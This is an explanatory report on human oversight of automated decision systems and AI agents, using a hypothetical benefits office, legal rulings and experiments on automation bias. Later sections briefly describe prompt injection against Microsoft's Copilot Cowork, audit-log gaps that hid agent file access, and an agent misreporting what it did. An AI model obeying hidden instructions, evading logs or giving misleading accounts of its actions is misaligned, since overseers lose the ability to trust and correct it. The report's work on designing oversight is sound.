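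People watching a system need to be able to act before an output takes effect, however long the delay. If the benefits office held all its suspensions until a review on Friday, the reviewers could still protect each claimant's payment. If the suspensions had already taken effect by then, the reviewers could only repair the damage and improve the following week's flags.

Some systems act too fast for anyone to monitor and correct them as they run. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency braking, which works before a person could correct it. People can still control it by setting its trigger distance in advance and revising the setting after seeing how the car behaves. Scale causes the same difficulty. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that adding a person does not guarantee effective control over a system whose pace and scale far exceed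 human capabilities.

Baum and Laux argue that someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judging it is not an overseer, and that well-prepared people watching a system may protect the public better. They accept that one person can do both jobs but warn that people who keep a process running may lose the distance they need to criticise it. If the office can't avoid giving one person both jobs, someone independent should examine the overall pattern.

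For the claimant, though, a gate has an advantage over a switch even when the people operating it are ordinary and overworked. If they fall behind, cases wait and payments continue with a gate, but payments stop with a switch. The gate loses this advantage if people clear the queue by approving files without reading them. A switch is better where delay is the greater danger, as with an alarm for patients in intensive care.

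### How many wrong flags can five caseworkers catch?

A reviewer can calculate before launch whether people will have time to check every case. With no other work, the five caseworkers would have about ten minutes per flag. If other duties leave each of them two hours a day for flags, they have 600 minutes in total for 200 flags, or 3 minutes per flag. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, they can check 50 flags, a quarter of the total.

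Suppose also that 20 of the 200 flags are wrong. A caseworker who checks a wrong flag notices the error 70% of the time, and one who has noticed an error overrides the flag 90% of the time. The average number of wrong flags that the office catches each day is

20 × 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 3.15

The office therefore catches about 3 of the 20, and about 17 people a day wrongly lose their payments. All these figures are invented, and the office would have to measure its own detection rate. The calculation also assumes that wrong flags are as likely as any others to be among the 50.

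The 70% applies only to wrong flags that someone has checked, and the 90% only to errors that someone has noticed. If a vendor truthfully reports that staff override 90% of the errors they notice, a buyer might take this to mean that the office catches 90% of all errors, when in this example it catches about 16%.

The same arithmetic shows which changes would help most.

| Change | Wrong flags caught per day | People wrongly suspended per day |
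|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 17 |
| Caseworkers notice and override every error they check | 5 | 15 |
| Each caseworker has four hours instead of two | 6 | 14 |
| The office picks the 50 flags so that they include half of the wrong ones | 6 | 14 |
| The system produces only 50 flags, with the same share of errors | 3 | 2 |
| Flags lapse unless a caseworker confirms them | 3 | 2 |

Even perfect vigilance saves only two more people, because nobody opens the other 150 files. The last two changes work much better because nothing happens to a claimant until someone has read their file. But if unopened flags lapse, about 135 of those that lapse each day will be correct, and the office will keep paying those claims. To avoid both kinds of mistake, the office would have to check everything, which would take 40 hours of work a day, or six full-time caseworkers.

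The office might prefer to give every flag 3 minutes. If caseworkers still overrode 90% of the errors they noticed, this would catch more errors than checking 50 flags properly only if they noticed more than 17.5% of errors in 3 minutes. They may or may not notice that many. If the decisive record takes 5 minutes to arrive from another department, a 3-minute check will miss any error that depends on it.

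*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports a workshop study that put people under much greater time pressure. Psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline marks. Some focused on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, though the worst errors are unlikely to be there.

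The participants also wanted to know more clearly what their role and responsibilities were. The workshops were small and explored what overseers need, so they can't show which approach finds the most errors. But they suggest that the office should decide in advance which flags get a full check, because otherwise each caseworker will invent a method. The office should also fully check some flags chosen at random, because it will never learn what its rule misses if it checks only the flags the rule selects.

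The 20 wrong flags may have a common cause, which the calculation doesn't take into account. If 14 of them come from one employer's change of name, catching one could help staff find all 14, provided that the caseworker reports it and someone searches the day's list for the same employer. Catching 3 errors a day could then be enough to find the fault within a day or two. If nobody looks for patterns across cases, catching 3 errors would only cancel those 3 flags.

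### When the law counts human involvement as meaningful

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a general right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid this rule by having someone sign each decision.

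A woman was unable to get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave a lender her score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. As Baum and Laux summarise the ruling, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the other party "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter into a contract. A similar argument could apply to the benefits office if its caseworkers almost never cancelled a flag, although the SCHUFA case concerned a score that passed from one organisation to another.

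Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *Humans in the Loop*, an article from LOTI, London local government's technology office, discussed this phrase while the law was still a Bill. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that since 5 February 2026, people subject to a significant, solely automated decision that uses personal data have been entitled to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

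The ICO applies the test to recruitment. A person has to be involved in the decision on every candidate, including those with low scores, and helping to design the scoring model is not enough. By that reasoning, a British office using the benefits system would make 150 solely automated decisions a day, even if its caseworkers examined the other 50 files carefully.

These safeguards do not apply when human involvement is meaningful, even if the AI system still strongly influences the result. Organisations therefore have an incentive to call their staff's involvement meaningful, so a reviewer should ask for evidence, such as how long staff spend on each file and how often they disagree with the system.

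Huq argues that an older rule fills part of the gap for public authorities. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the education secretary had ordered a council to abandon its plan to keep selective grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time without the teachers' cooperation, but he had not found out whether it could. The case established that a public authority must take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needs for a decision. Huq would extend this duty to the reliability of any AI system that officials substantially rely on.

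This is an argument about how courts should apply the rule. Even if courts accept it, the standard is lenient, because they intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. An office that had tested its system badly might meet that standard, but one that had relied heavily on the system without asking about its error rate would be more likely to fail.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a September report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. These are recommendations to the government, not law. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee wants reviewers to be sufficiently informed and independent to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick,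 a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available. A caseworker who reaches a well-informed, independent view at two minutes past five meets the committee's condition but is too late to prevent the suspension.

### Tracking and tracing

Lawyers and campaigners argued about meaningful human control of autonomous weapons before the idea spread to office software. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on philosophical work about free will to propose two conditions that such control must meet. These conditions apply to the whole arrangement of people and machines, including choices people made long before the system ran.

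The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. Good results alone don't show that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

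The benefits system could have the same fault. The office stops a payment because the claimant is not entitled to it, while the system flags cases that resemble past suspensions. A reviewer can check for this by changing one fact at a time in a test file. Changing the employer's name should not affect the flag, but adding a large undeclared income should.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand it properly and to recognise their own moral responsibility for what it does. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians, quotes the original requirement that the system's actions be "traceable to a proper moral understanding". Responsibility can also begin well before the harmful event. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving.

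Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to pilots whose aircraft have automatic collision-avoidance systems. Pilots should check beforehand, or have someone check for them, that these systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. A pilot who could have checked and didn't may be responsible for the result. If the check would not have revealed the problem, responsibility may lie with the designers or inspectors. Likewise, if a caseworker discovers that cancelling a flag needs the signature of a supervisor who has gone home, much of the responsibility lies with whoever approved that arrangement.

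Meeting both conditions does not make a system good, since people can fully control it and use it for bad ends. The tracking condition also doesn't specify whose reasons should count. A city treasurer who wants to reduce spending and a caseworker who wants every entitled person to be paid could disagree about whether the same system is under proper control. The city has to settle that disagreement before anyone can test for tracking.

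### Why a safe stop is harder than a stop

A stop button ends the system's activity, but it doesn't undo what the system has already started. Suppose the benefits office halts its system at three in the afternoon. No new flags appear, but the morning's 200 are still pending and will take effect at five if the payments software enforces the deadline. Stopping the system may also have shut down the screen caseworkers use to cancel flags. Some claimants may already have lost a payment without receiving the letter that explains how to object.

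A system's safe state depends on the work it does. A factory robot is usually safe when it stands still, but a patient can be harmed if an insulin pump stops. In the benefits office, a safe stop would keep payments going and prevent pending flags from taking effect. It would also produce a list of that day's suspensions for someone authorized to reverse them, and show which letters had gone out.

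The vendor can't arrange this alone if another company owns the payments software, nor can the office if the vendor controls the flags, so they have to agree on it before launch. They can then test it in a drill.

A person can stop part of an AI system and leave the rest running. In Gaube and colleagues' medical example, the clinical lead suspends the AI tool only for the conditions it handles badly and reports the fault to the vendor. The benefits office could similarly switch off only the flags for people with irregular wages. People are likely to use a partial stop sooner because they don't have to be sure that the whole system is failing, but it is safe only if they know how far the fault extends.

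While the system is off, something else has to do its work. The benefits office could pay every claim for a few days and accept the cost, return to its old rules for choosing claims to examine, or have caseworkers pick claims at random. If each caseworker spent two hours a day on this, at 12 minutes a claim, they could examine 50 claims a day between them. An emergency call centre could not pause its work and would need trained staff ready to take over at once.

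Staff may also have lost the skill to do the work themselves. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI get less practice and less feedback, so their expertise can decline. A caseworker hired after the launch may never have chosen a claim for investigation without a flag. If the old method is the fallback, caseworkers need to keep practising it, and the office has to count those hours in the system's cost.

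The fallback also affects whether anyone will stop the system. A manager who knows that stopping it means paying a few doubtful claims can act on a suspicion, but one who expects the whole office to stop working will wait for proof while more claimants lose their payments. A reviewer should therefore ask how many days the office could manage without the system and who has agreed to bear the cost.

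The office must also decide who may restart the system and what evidence they need that the fault is gone. Restarting can itself create an overload. After three days off, the system could process the backlog and produce 600 flags on its first morning back, when the five caseworkers would still have time to check only 50.

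## How often do people catch a system's errors?

The calculation for the benefits office assumed that caseworkers notice 70% of the wrong flags they check and act on 90% of those, so they cancel 63% of the wrong flags they check. Nobody can look up the true figure for a new system, because it depends on the task, the people and how often the system is wrong. In recent experiments, qualified people have done worse than 63%, and some have done worse with an AI's help than without it.

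### When a medical AI starts to fail

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI gave a recommendation on each one, and participants had read that it was 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had edited the recommendations so that 90% were correct for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

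Half of the participants saw the recommendation before classifying the sound. The other half classified the sound themselves, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Psychologists call the second approach a cognitive forcing technique because it makes people think before the AI can influence them.

Participants' average accuracy fell from about 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Every recommendation in the last ten was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants overrode 58% of the errors. Random guessing would have overridden about 50%.

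Judging first did not help overall. On the last ten recordings, the people who judged first scored 52%, against 65% for the others. The first answers of those who judged first stayed about as accurate as before, even with the mismatched pictures, so some of them must have given up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed changes in the system. People can evidently override individual errors without concluding that the system is failing. A caseworker could likewise cancel six flags in an afternoon and still think the system works.

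The study had only 48 participants, 18 of them students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants couldn't examine a patient or see other clinical information, either of which might have helped them. They also had no competing duties or time pressure, so catching errors could be harder in a busy clinic. The AI got worse quickly and in the same order for everybody, whereas a real fault might be subtler or come and go. The researchers can't separate the effect of the wrong recommendations from that of the mismatched pictures in the last ten recordings.

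### Learning from results

Over months of work, caseworkers might learn from results which flags to distrust. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn this way. In the first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with the same disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and learned at once whether the patient recovered. In both groups, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the labels were wrong.

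The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They later rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving an average of 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others. The correct rating was 50 for both groups.

This could happen because physicians who followed the labels treated more "highly sensitive" patients and so saw more of them recover. At those rates, a physician would treat about 27 of these patients and see 19 recover, and treat about 17 of the others and see 12 recover. The recovery rate is the same in both groups, but the larger number of recoveries seemed to confirm the labels.

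In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both. Each physician left an average of about 25 patients untreated, of whom about 18 would be expected to recover.

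The tasks were artificial, and the physicians saw no patient histories. The researchers recruited them through an online platform and relied on self-reports of their profession. The researchers did not say whether anyone had validated the AI, so the physicians may have assumed that somebody had. No group received the same labels from a human expert, so the experiments can't show that a label from an AI is especially persuasive.

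Caseworkers would have even less to learn from than the physicians, who saw every patient's outcome. The benefits office hears mainly from claimants who appeal. If a claimant wrongly loses her payment and doesn't know how to object, her file looks the same as one where the suspension was correct.

### Why qualified people miss errors

Automation bias can lead people, including experts, to do nothing because the system gave no alert, or to follow its advice despite evidence against it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites studies in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

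Anchoring is a related problem, in which people start from the AI's answer and look for evidence that fits it. Anchoring can't fully explain the heart-sound results, though, because half of the participants had reached their own answer before they saw the AI's.

Loss of confidence may explain more. As the AI got worse, the participants who judged first became less sure of their initial answers, although those answers did not become less accurate. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who had read that the AI was 96% accurate doubted themselves when they disagreed with it.

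Checking is even harder when errors are rare. A caseworker who checks ten flags a day sees about one wrong flag a day if 10% are wrong, but only one every two weeks if 1% are wrong. People struggle to stay alert for something that almost never happens, particularly when the system has a good record. Improving a system can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) also attributes it to lack of practice. Schlicker and colleagues cite an observational study of endoscopists as evidence of this risk, but their own experiment was too short to test it. If an office measures its caseworkers' detection rate at launch, that rate may have changed three years later.

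### Two standards of success

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for judging whether oversight has succeeded. One is that people and the AI together do better than the AI alone. The other is that they do at least as well as people without the AI. The participants in their experiment never met both standards at once. On the first ten recordings, they scored 81%, but would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation. On the other thirty, they did better than the failing AI but worse than unaided people.

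The standard for judging caseworkers and the system together depends on what the benefits office would do otherwise. If it would let the system run without caseworkers, it should ask whether they improve on the system. If it would have caseworkers choose claims for investigation themselves, it should ask whether the system makes their decisions worse. A vendor's accuracy figure is not enough to answer either question, so a reviewer needs measurements of the people alone, the system alone and the two together.

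Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. The same experimental set-up, used for two different tasks, produced both patterns.

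| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The researchers' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. This is a problem for oversight, since organisations often buy a system because it does better than their staff.

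Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated work, and results varied so much between experiments that we can learn little about any one system from the averages. Most of these people were also using AI to do a task, not guarding against its failures. Still, the results point in the same direction as those of the earlier, largely separate research.

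A good system is hard to improve, as arithmetic shows. Suppose caseworkers cancel 63% of the wrong flags they check, but also 5% of the correct ones.

| Out of 10,000 flags checked | 10% of flags are wrong | 1% of flags are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags that caseworkers cancel | 630 | 63 |
| Correct flags that caseworkers cancel | 450 | 495 |
| Correct outcomes without caseworkers | 9,000 | 9,900 |
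| Correct outcomes with caseworkers | 9,180 | 9,468 |

With these invented rates, caseworkers improve accuracy only if more than about 7% of the flags are wrong. But accuracy gives equal weight to suspending a payment wrongly and continuing one that should have stopped, and the office may not. If it considers one wrongful suspension as bad as ten payments that should have stopped, the caseworkers are worth having even when only 1% of the flags are wrong. The office has to decide how to weigh the two mistakes before anyone can judge whether its oversight works.

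### Overseers who add bias

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether people correct an AI's discrimination, as organisations often expect them to. In the study, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a generic AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They followed the advice in about 55% of cases, whichever AI gave it, and did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which published a summary of the research, warns that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

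People can also adopt a system's bias. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, cites a hiring experiment in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates.

Recruiters did better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in shortlists. On a scale where higher scores are fairer, the AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their own and 0.791 after recruiters had chosen among them. Recruiters who searched without recommendations scored 0.813. Whether the recruiters' oversight succeeded therefore depends on whether the employer compares the result with the AI alone or with recruiters working without it.

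Overrides can introduce bias as well as remove it. Green cites evidence that US judges often override algorithmic recommendations to release defendants, and that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lending system that flags uncertain predictions. A lender might respond to a flag by approving an applicant about whom the model had too little data. But the lender might also reject someone the model would have accepted, and if such rejections fall mostly on one group, that group would be better off with no human involved. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, considers human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases, but these are also the cases where a lender's prejudice can most affect the decision.

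It can be hard to tell which overrides are mistakes. Every heart sound in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment had a reference diagnosis, but there is no equivalent for a fair shortlist. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that an unstable standard for an unbiased outcome makes it much harder to establish whether automation bias unduly influenced an overseer. An employer needs a definition of fairness to measure its recruiters' oversight, and should settle on one before it sees the results.

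### Can oversight rules give false reassurance?

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of these restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen relied on human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

According to Green, none of these approaches reliably protects people. Rules about solely automated decisions miss most high-stakes systems, because those already have a person somewhere in the process, and an agency can avoid the rules by adding a nominal sign-off. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and most of the evidence he reviews suggests that they override algorithms in the wrong cases. The policies do not define meaningful involvement, and the measures they recommend, such as explanations, often fail to help people find errors.

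Green also argues that such rules may lead a legislature to accept a flawed algorithm that it would never let decide alone, even if the person given the final say can't correct it. In the 2016 *Loomis* case, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. Green finds this contradictory, because if the score changes no sentences, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change some, the judge's discretion does not remove the court's concerns about its errors.

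Agencies can then use an algorithm while avoiding responsibility for its flaws. Austria's public employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, then answered criticism by calling it only a "second opinion". In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial-recognition match. The police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

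The same reassurance appears in public registers where governments describe the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines the entry for Avola, a decision-support system for caseworkers, and finds the entry's emphasis on their discretion "comforting but shaky". Caseworkers may trust Avola because they think it simply applies the law, and their managers may encourage that trust.

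Green would keep human oversight, but he would require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public review and approval before using it. He says that officials who trust a system only if people often override it should improve the system or stop using it.

There are good reasons to think this argument is too broad. Green defines oversight as a person's judgement at the moment of each prediction, so his evidence has little bearing on people who look for patterns across cases. He also mentions an evaluation showing that people do sometimes help: in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

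The best counterexample also comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which some workers saw an algorithm's predictions when deciding which cases to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the agency put fewer Black children under surveillance. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk, but did not follow the predictions mechanically. This result meets the standard of doing no worse than unaided people, on an outcome that matters much more than accuracy on a test. The paper also finds that people and the algorithm together would do better than full automation, but this is less certain because it comes from simulations.

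Michigan's fraud-detection system, MIDAS, made many false accusations even when a person reviewed the case. In an article also called *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe how it accused people of unemployment fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't check and, if they didn't reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others to begin with, so the gap doesn't measure the reviewers' effect. Either way, no benefits office should launch a system if 44% of its accusations are still wrong after human review.

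These examples weaken any claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they do little to weaken Green's proposal. Grimon and Mills produced the kind of evidence he wants agencies to have, and an agency without it can't assume its own staff will do as well.

### Other reasons to involve a person

Having a person in the loop may be worthwhile even if they catch few errors. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that such a person can serve. The last column below shows how each role applies to the benefits office.

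| Role | What the person is there to do | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix wrong, unsuitable or biased outputs | Fewer wrong suspensions than without the caseworkers |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Payments continue during a drill |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for decisions | Claimants know what to dispute |
| Dignitary | Treat the people affected as people | A claimant can explain her situation to someone before losing money |
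| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Whoever answers had the power to change it |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | Only that someone is present |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Claimants have time to reply |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job | The job still exists |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Claimants who struggle with the website can still respond |

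One caseworker can serve several of these roles, and the roles can conflict. Friction protects claimants by taking time, while a manager who wants error correction on 200 flags a day will want each check to be quick. An office might also prefer not to admit to some of the roles. One is to answer for the outcome without the power to change it, which the researcher M.C. Elish calls being a "moral crumple zone". The person takes the blame, as the front of a car takes the impact of a crash, and this protects the system and the people who chose it.

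Crootof and colleagues criticise policymakers who see something a machine does badly, add a person who does it well, and expect to get the best of both. They take no side on whether machines or people should decide, but they warn that the combination can fail in ways that neither would alone. In 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS *John McCain* did what an overseer should when he distrusted a faulty navigation system and switched it to manual mode. He did not know that the design removed safeguards in that mode and let different helmsmen transfer steering control without realising it. The display that showed who was steering used such small type that neither helmsman noticed the mistake. Ten sailors died in the collision that followed.

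### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Evidence is mixed on whether people make better decisions when asked to judge before seeing the system's output. Green cites experiments in which this helped, but it did not help in the heart-sound experiment. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may preserve skills, and it could also give the office a running record of how well its caseworkers do unaided. But it takes time that caseworkers may not have.

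Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations had no significant effect, but their 2026 analysis links explanations to larger improvements over people working without AI. That link might be due to other features of the experiments that used explanations, and Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more. Displaying the AI's confidence also made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. A reviewer should test both features before relying on them as safeguards.

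Dividing the work looks more promising. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better, by both standards, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. Nobody has yet shown that the division itself causes the improvement. In the benefits office, the system could collect income records and a caseworker could decide what they mean, without ever having to dispute a flag.

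Improving the system's advice has more direct support. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment followed fair and unfair advice equally often, so fairer advice changed their decisions, while oversight did not. The nationality result shows that improving the advice also has limits.

Schlicker and colleagues also want hospitals and developers to monitor results across many cases. They did not test this, but judging by their numbers, it could be powerful. If an AI is 96% accurate, the chance of four or more errors in ten recordings is less than one in 2,000. Anyone who compared the AI's answers with confirmed diagnoses would have had strong grounds for suspicion after the second set of ten, though most participants noticed nothing even by the end. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had the outcomes they needed for such a check, and a simple table of recovery rates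 would have shown that the labels were wrong.

Such monitoring is part of a broader approach that political theorists call institutionalised distrust. Democracies have elections, courts and separate powers because some officials will be unwise or dishonest. An office can likewise design oversight on the assumption that any caseworker will sometimes be tired, biased or wrong. It can have someone outside the team re-examine a random sample of files, change that person periodically so that they don't grow too close to the team, publish the results, and send appeals to people who had no part in the suspension. Each measure has a drawback. Rotation, for instance, removes auditors just as they have learned how the system fails.

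Adding a second caseworker to every check is the most obvious measure of this kind, but in the benefits office it would reduce the number of wrong flags caught from about three a day to about two. If two people each have a 63% chance of cancelling a wrong flag and judge independently, at least one of them will cancel it 86% of the time. But the office has time for only 50 checks a day, so it could examine only 25 flags instead of 50. It would catch even fewer wrong flags if both caseworkers deferred to the system for the same reasons.

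## Can people still oversee a system that acts on its own?

People can oversee an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a series of actions, but rarely by checking everything it does. They have to decide in advance what it may do, which actions need a person's approval and how they will find out about the other actions.

Suppose the vendor offers the benefits office an agent to replace the flagging system. For each claim, the agent opens the file, collects bank records, emails the employer about wages, updates the claimant's record, stops the payment and writes to the claimant. At 200 claims a day, it takes 1,200 steps. The five caseworkers have 600 minutes a day between them to check these steps, or 30 seconds a step.

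### What changes when the system acts

Small error rates add up over many steps. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, the agent completes all six without a mistake 94% of the time (0.99⁶), so about 12 of the 200 daily claims would contain at least one mistake. A 50-step task would be free of mistakes only about 61% of the time. Agents sometimes correct their own mistakes, but they can also build on them. If the agent collects the wrong person's bank records at the second step, the four remaining steps may look fine because they are consistent with those records.

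Some actions also can't be undone. If the system emails an employer and reveals that a member of staff claims benefits, a caseworker who reads the email an hour later can only apologise. Even a payment that the office can restore may not arrive before the rent is due.

The overseer may also see only the agent's own account of its work. The caseworker's screen might read "employer confirmed undeclared wages" when the employer's reply was about someone else with the same surname. Asking the agent for an explanation may not help, because the agent that made the mistake also writes the explanation.

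### What to ask before giving an agent access

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations that deploy agents should first assess and limit the risks by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. They should keep people meaningfully accountable, partly by defining the checkpoints where someone must give approval. The framework also calls for technical controls throughout the agent's life, and for giving end users enough information and training to meet their responsibilities.

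A review of a particular agent should start with its permissions. The reviewer needs a list of everything the agent could do with its access, which is often much longer than the list of what the office wants it to do. The benefits agent has to read wage records but doesn't need to edit them. It should also have its own account instead of using a caseworker's login, so that the office can tell their actions apart and cut off the agent without cutting off the caseworker. Microsoft describes tools for this, including verifiable identities for agents, rules on which tools each agent may use, and controls that let an administrator block an agent.

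For approval points, the reviewer should ask what happens when nobody answers a request, and whether a user can turn the requests off. If the action goes ahead after an hour without an answer, the office has the same problem as with unopened flags.

Whoever approves an action needs information that doesn't come through the agent. Before approving a suspension, they should see the employer's reply, the bank record entry and the exact letter to the claimant. Afterwards, someone should check the payments software to confirm what happened, because the agent could report stopping one payment without mentioning that it also stopped others.

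Logs need similar independence because a single log can miss activity. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot assistant to open files without the access appearing in the main audit log. A separate logging system had recorded the activity, so Microsoft could search more than 90 million entries to see whom the problem might have affected. Without that second system, it would have had no record to search. Microsoft found no evidence of harm to customers and repaired the main log. A reviewer can test for such gaps by having the agent perform ten known actions and counting how many appear in the log.

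Limits on spending, time and volume protect people even when nobody has noticed a fault. An agent that starts at 9:00 and finishes a claim a minute could work through all 200 by 12:20. If the office caps it at 50 suspensions a day, a fault can stop at most 50 payments before someone has to allow more.

Finally, somebody should try to undo each type of action before launch and time how long it takes. The office can make some actions reversible by delaying them. For example, holding outgoing emails for an hour gives a caseworker time to cancel one. To plan a safe stop, the office also needs to know what happens to a half-finished claim, such as one where the payment has stopped but the letter hasn't gone out.

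### Microsoft's review of Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work, went through the company's internal review for sensitive uses because it can take actions. More than 30% of the about 450 submissions to that review between July 2025 and June 2026 involved agents or systems with similar autonomy.

The reviewers worked with Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products, and identified three main areas of risk: manipulation, harmful content, and poor accuracy or robustness. Manipulation can come from users who word requests to get around the safeguards, or from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. The product team built its own tests for these risks and reports "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no success rates, so a customer can't tell how many attacks still worked.

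Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes anything the user hasn't already permitted. It treats outside material with caution and alerts the user to suspected hidden instructions. It refuses to assess individual employees' performance, and it labels its output so that recipients know AI helped produce it.

The agent also has no more access than the person using it, so it can't open a file that its user can't. This is a sensible default, but it is a loose limit when the user has wide access. A payroll manager can read everyone's salary and email the whole company, and relies on judgement to avoid emailing out the salaries. An agent working for that manager can also do both. An organisation could therefore give the agent less access than its user, especially where one mistake could expose many people's data.

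Microsoft released Cowork in stages, first to early-access customers in late March 2026 and then generally in June. This limited how many people a fault could reach while the team collected feedback. A staged release protects people only if bad results can stop the next stage, and Microsoft does not say what results would have delayed the June release.

Microsoft's list of risks does not include users who approve requests without reading them. Approval is the main protection against an unwanted email, so an organisation that buys Cowork would need to test for itself whether users read requests before approving them.

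### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Claude Code is its agent for writing and running software.

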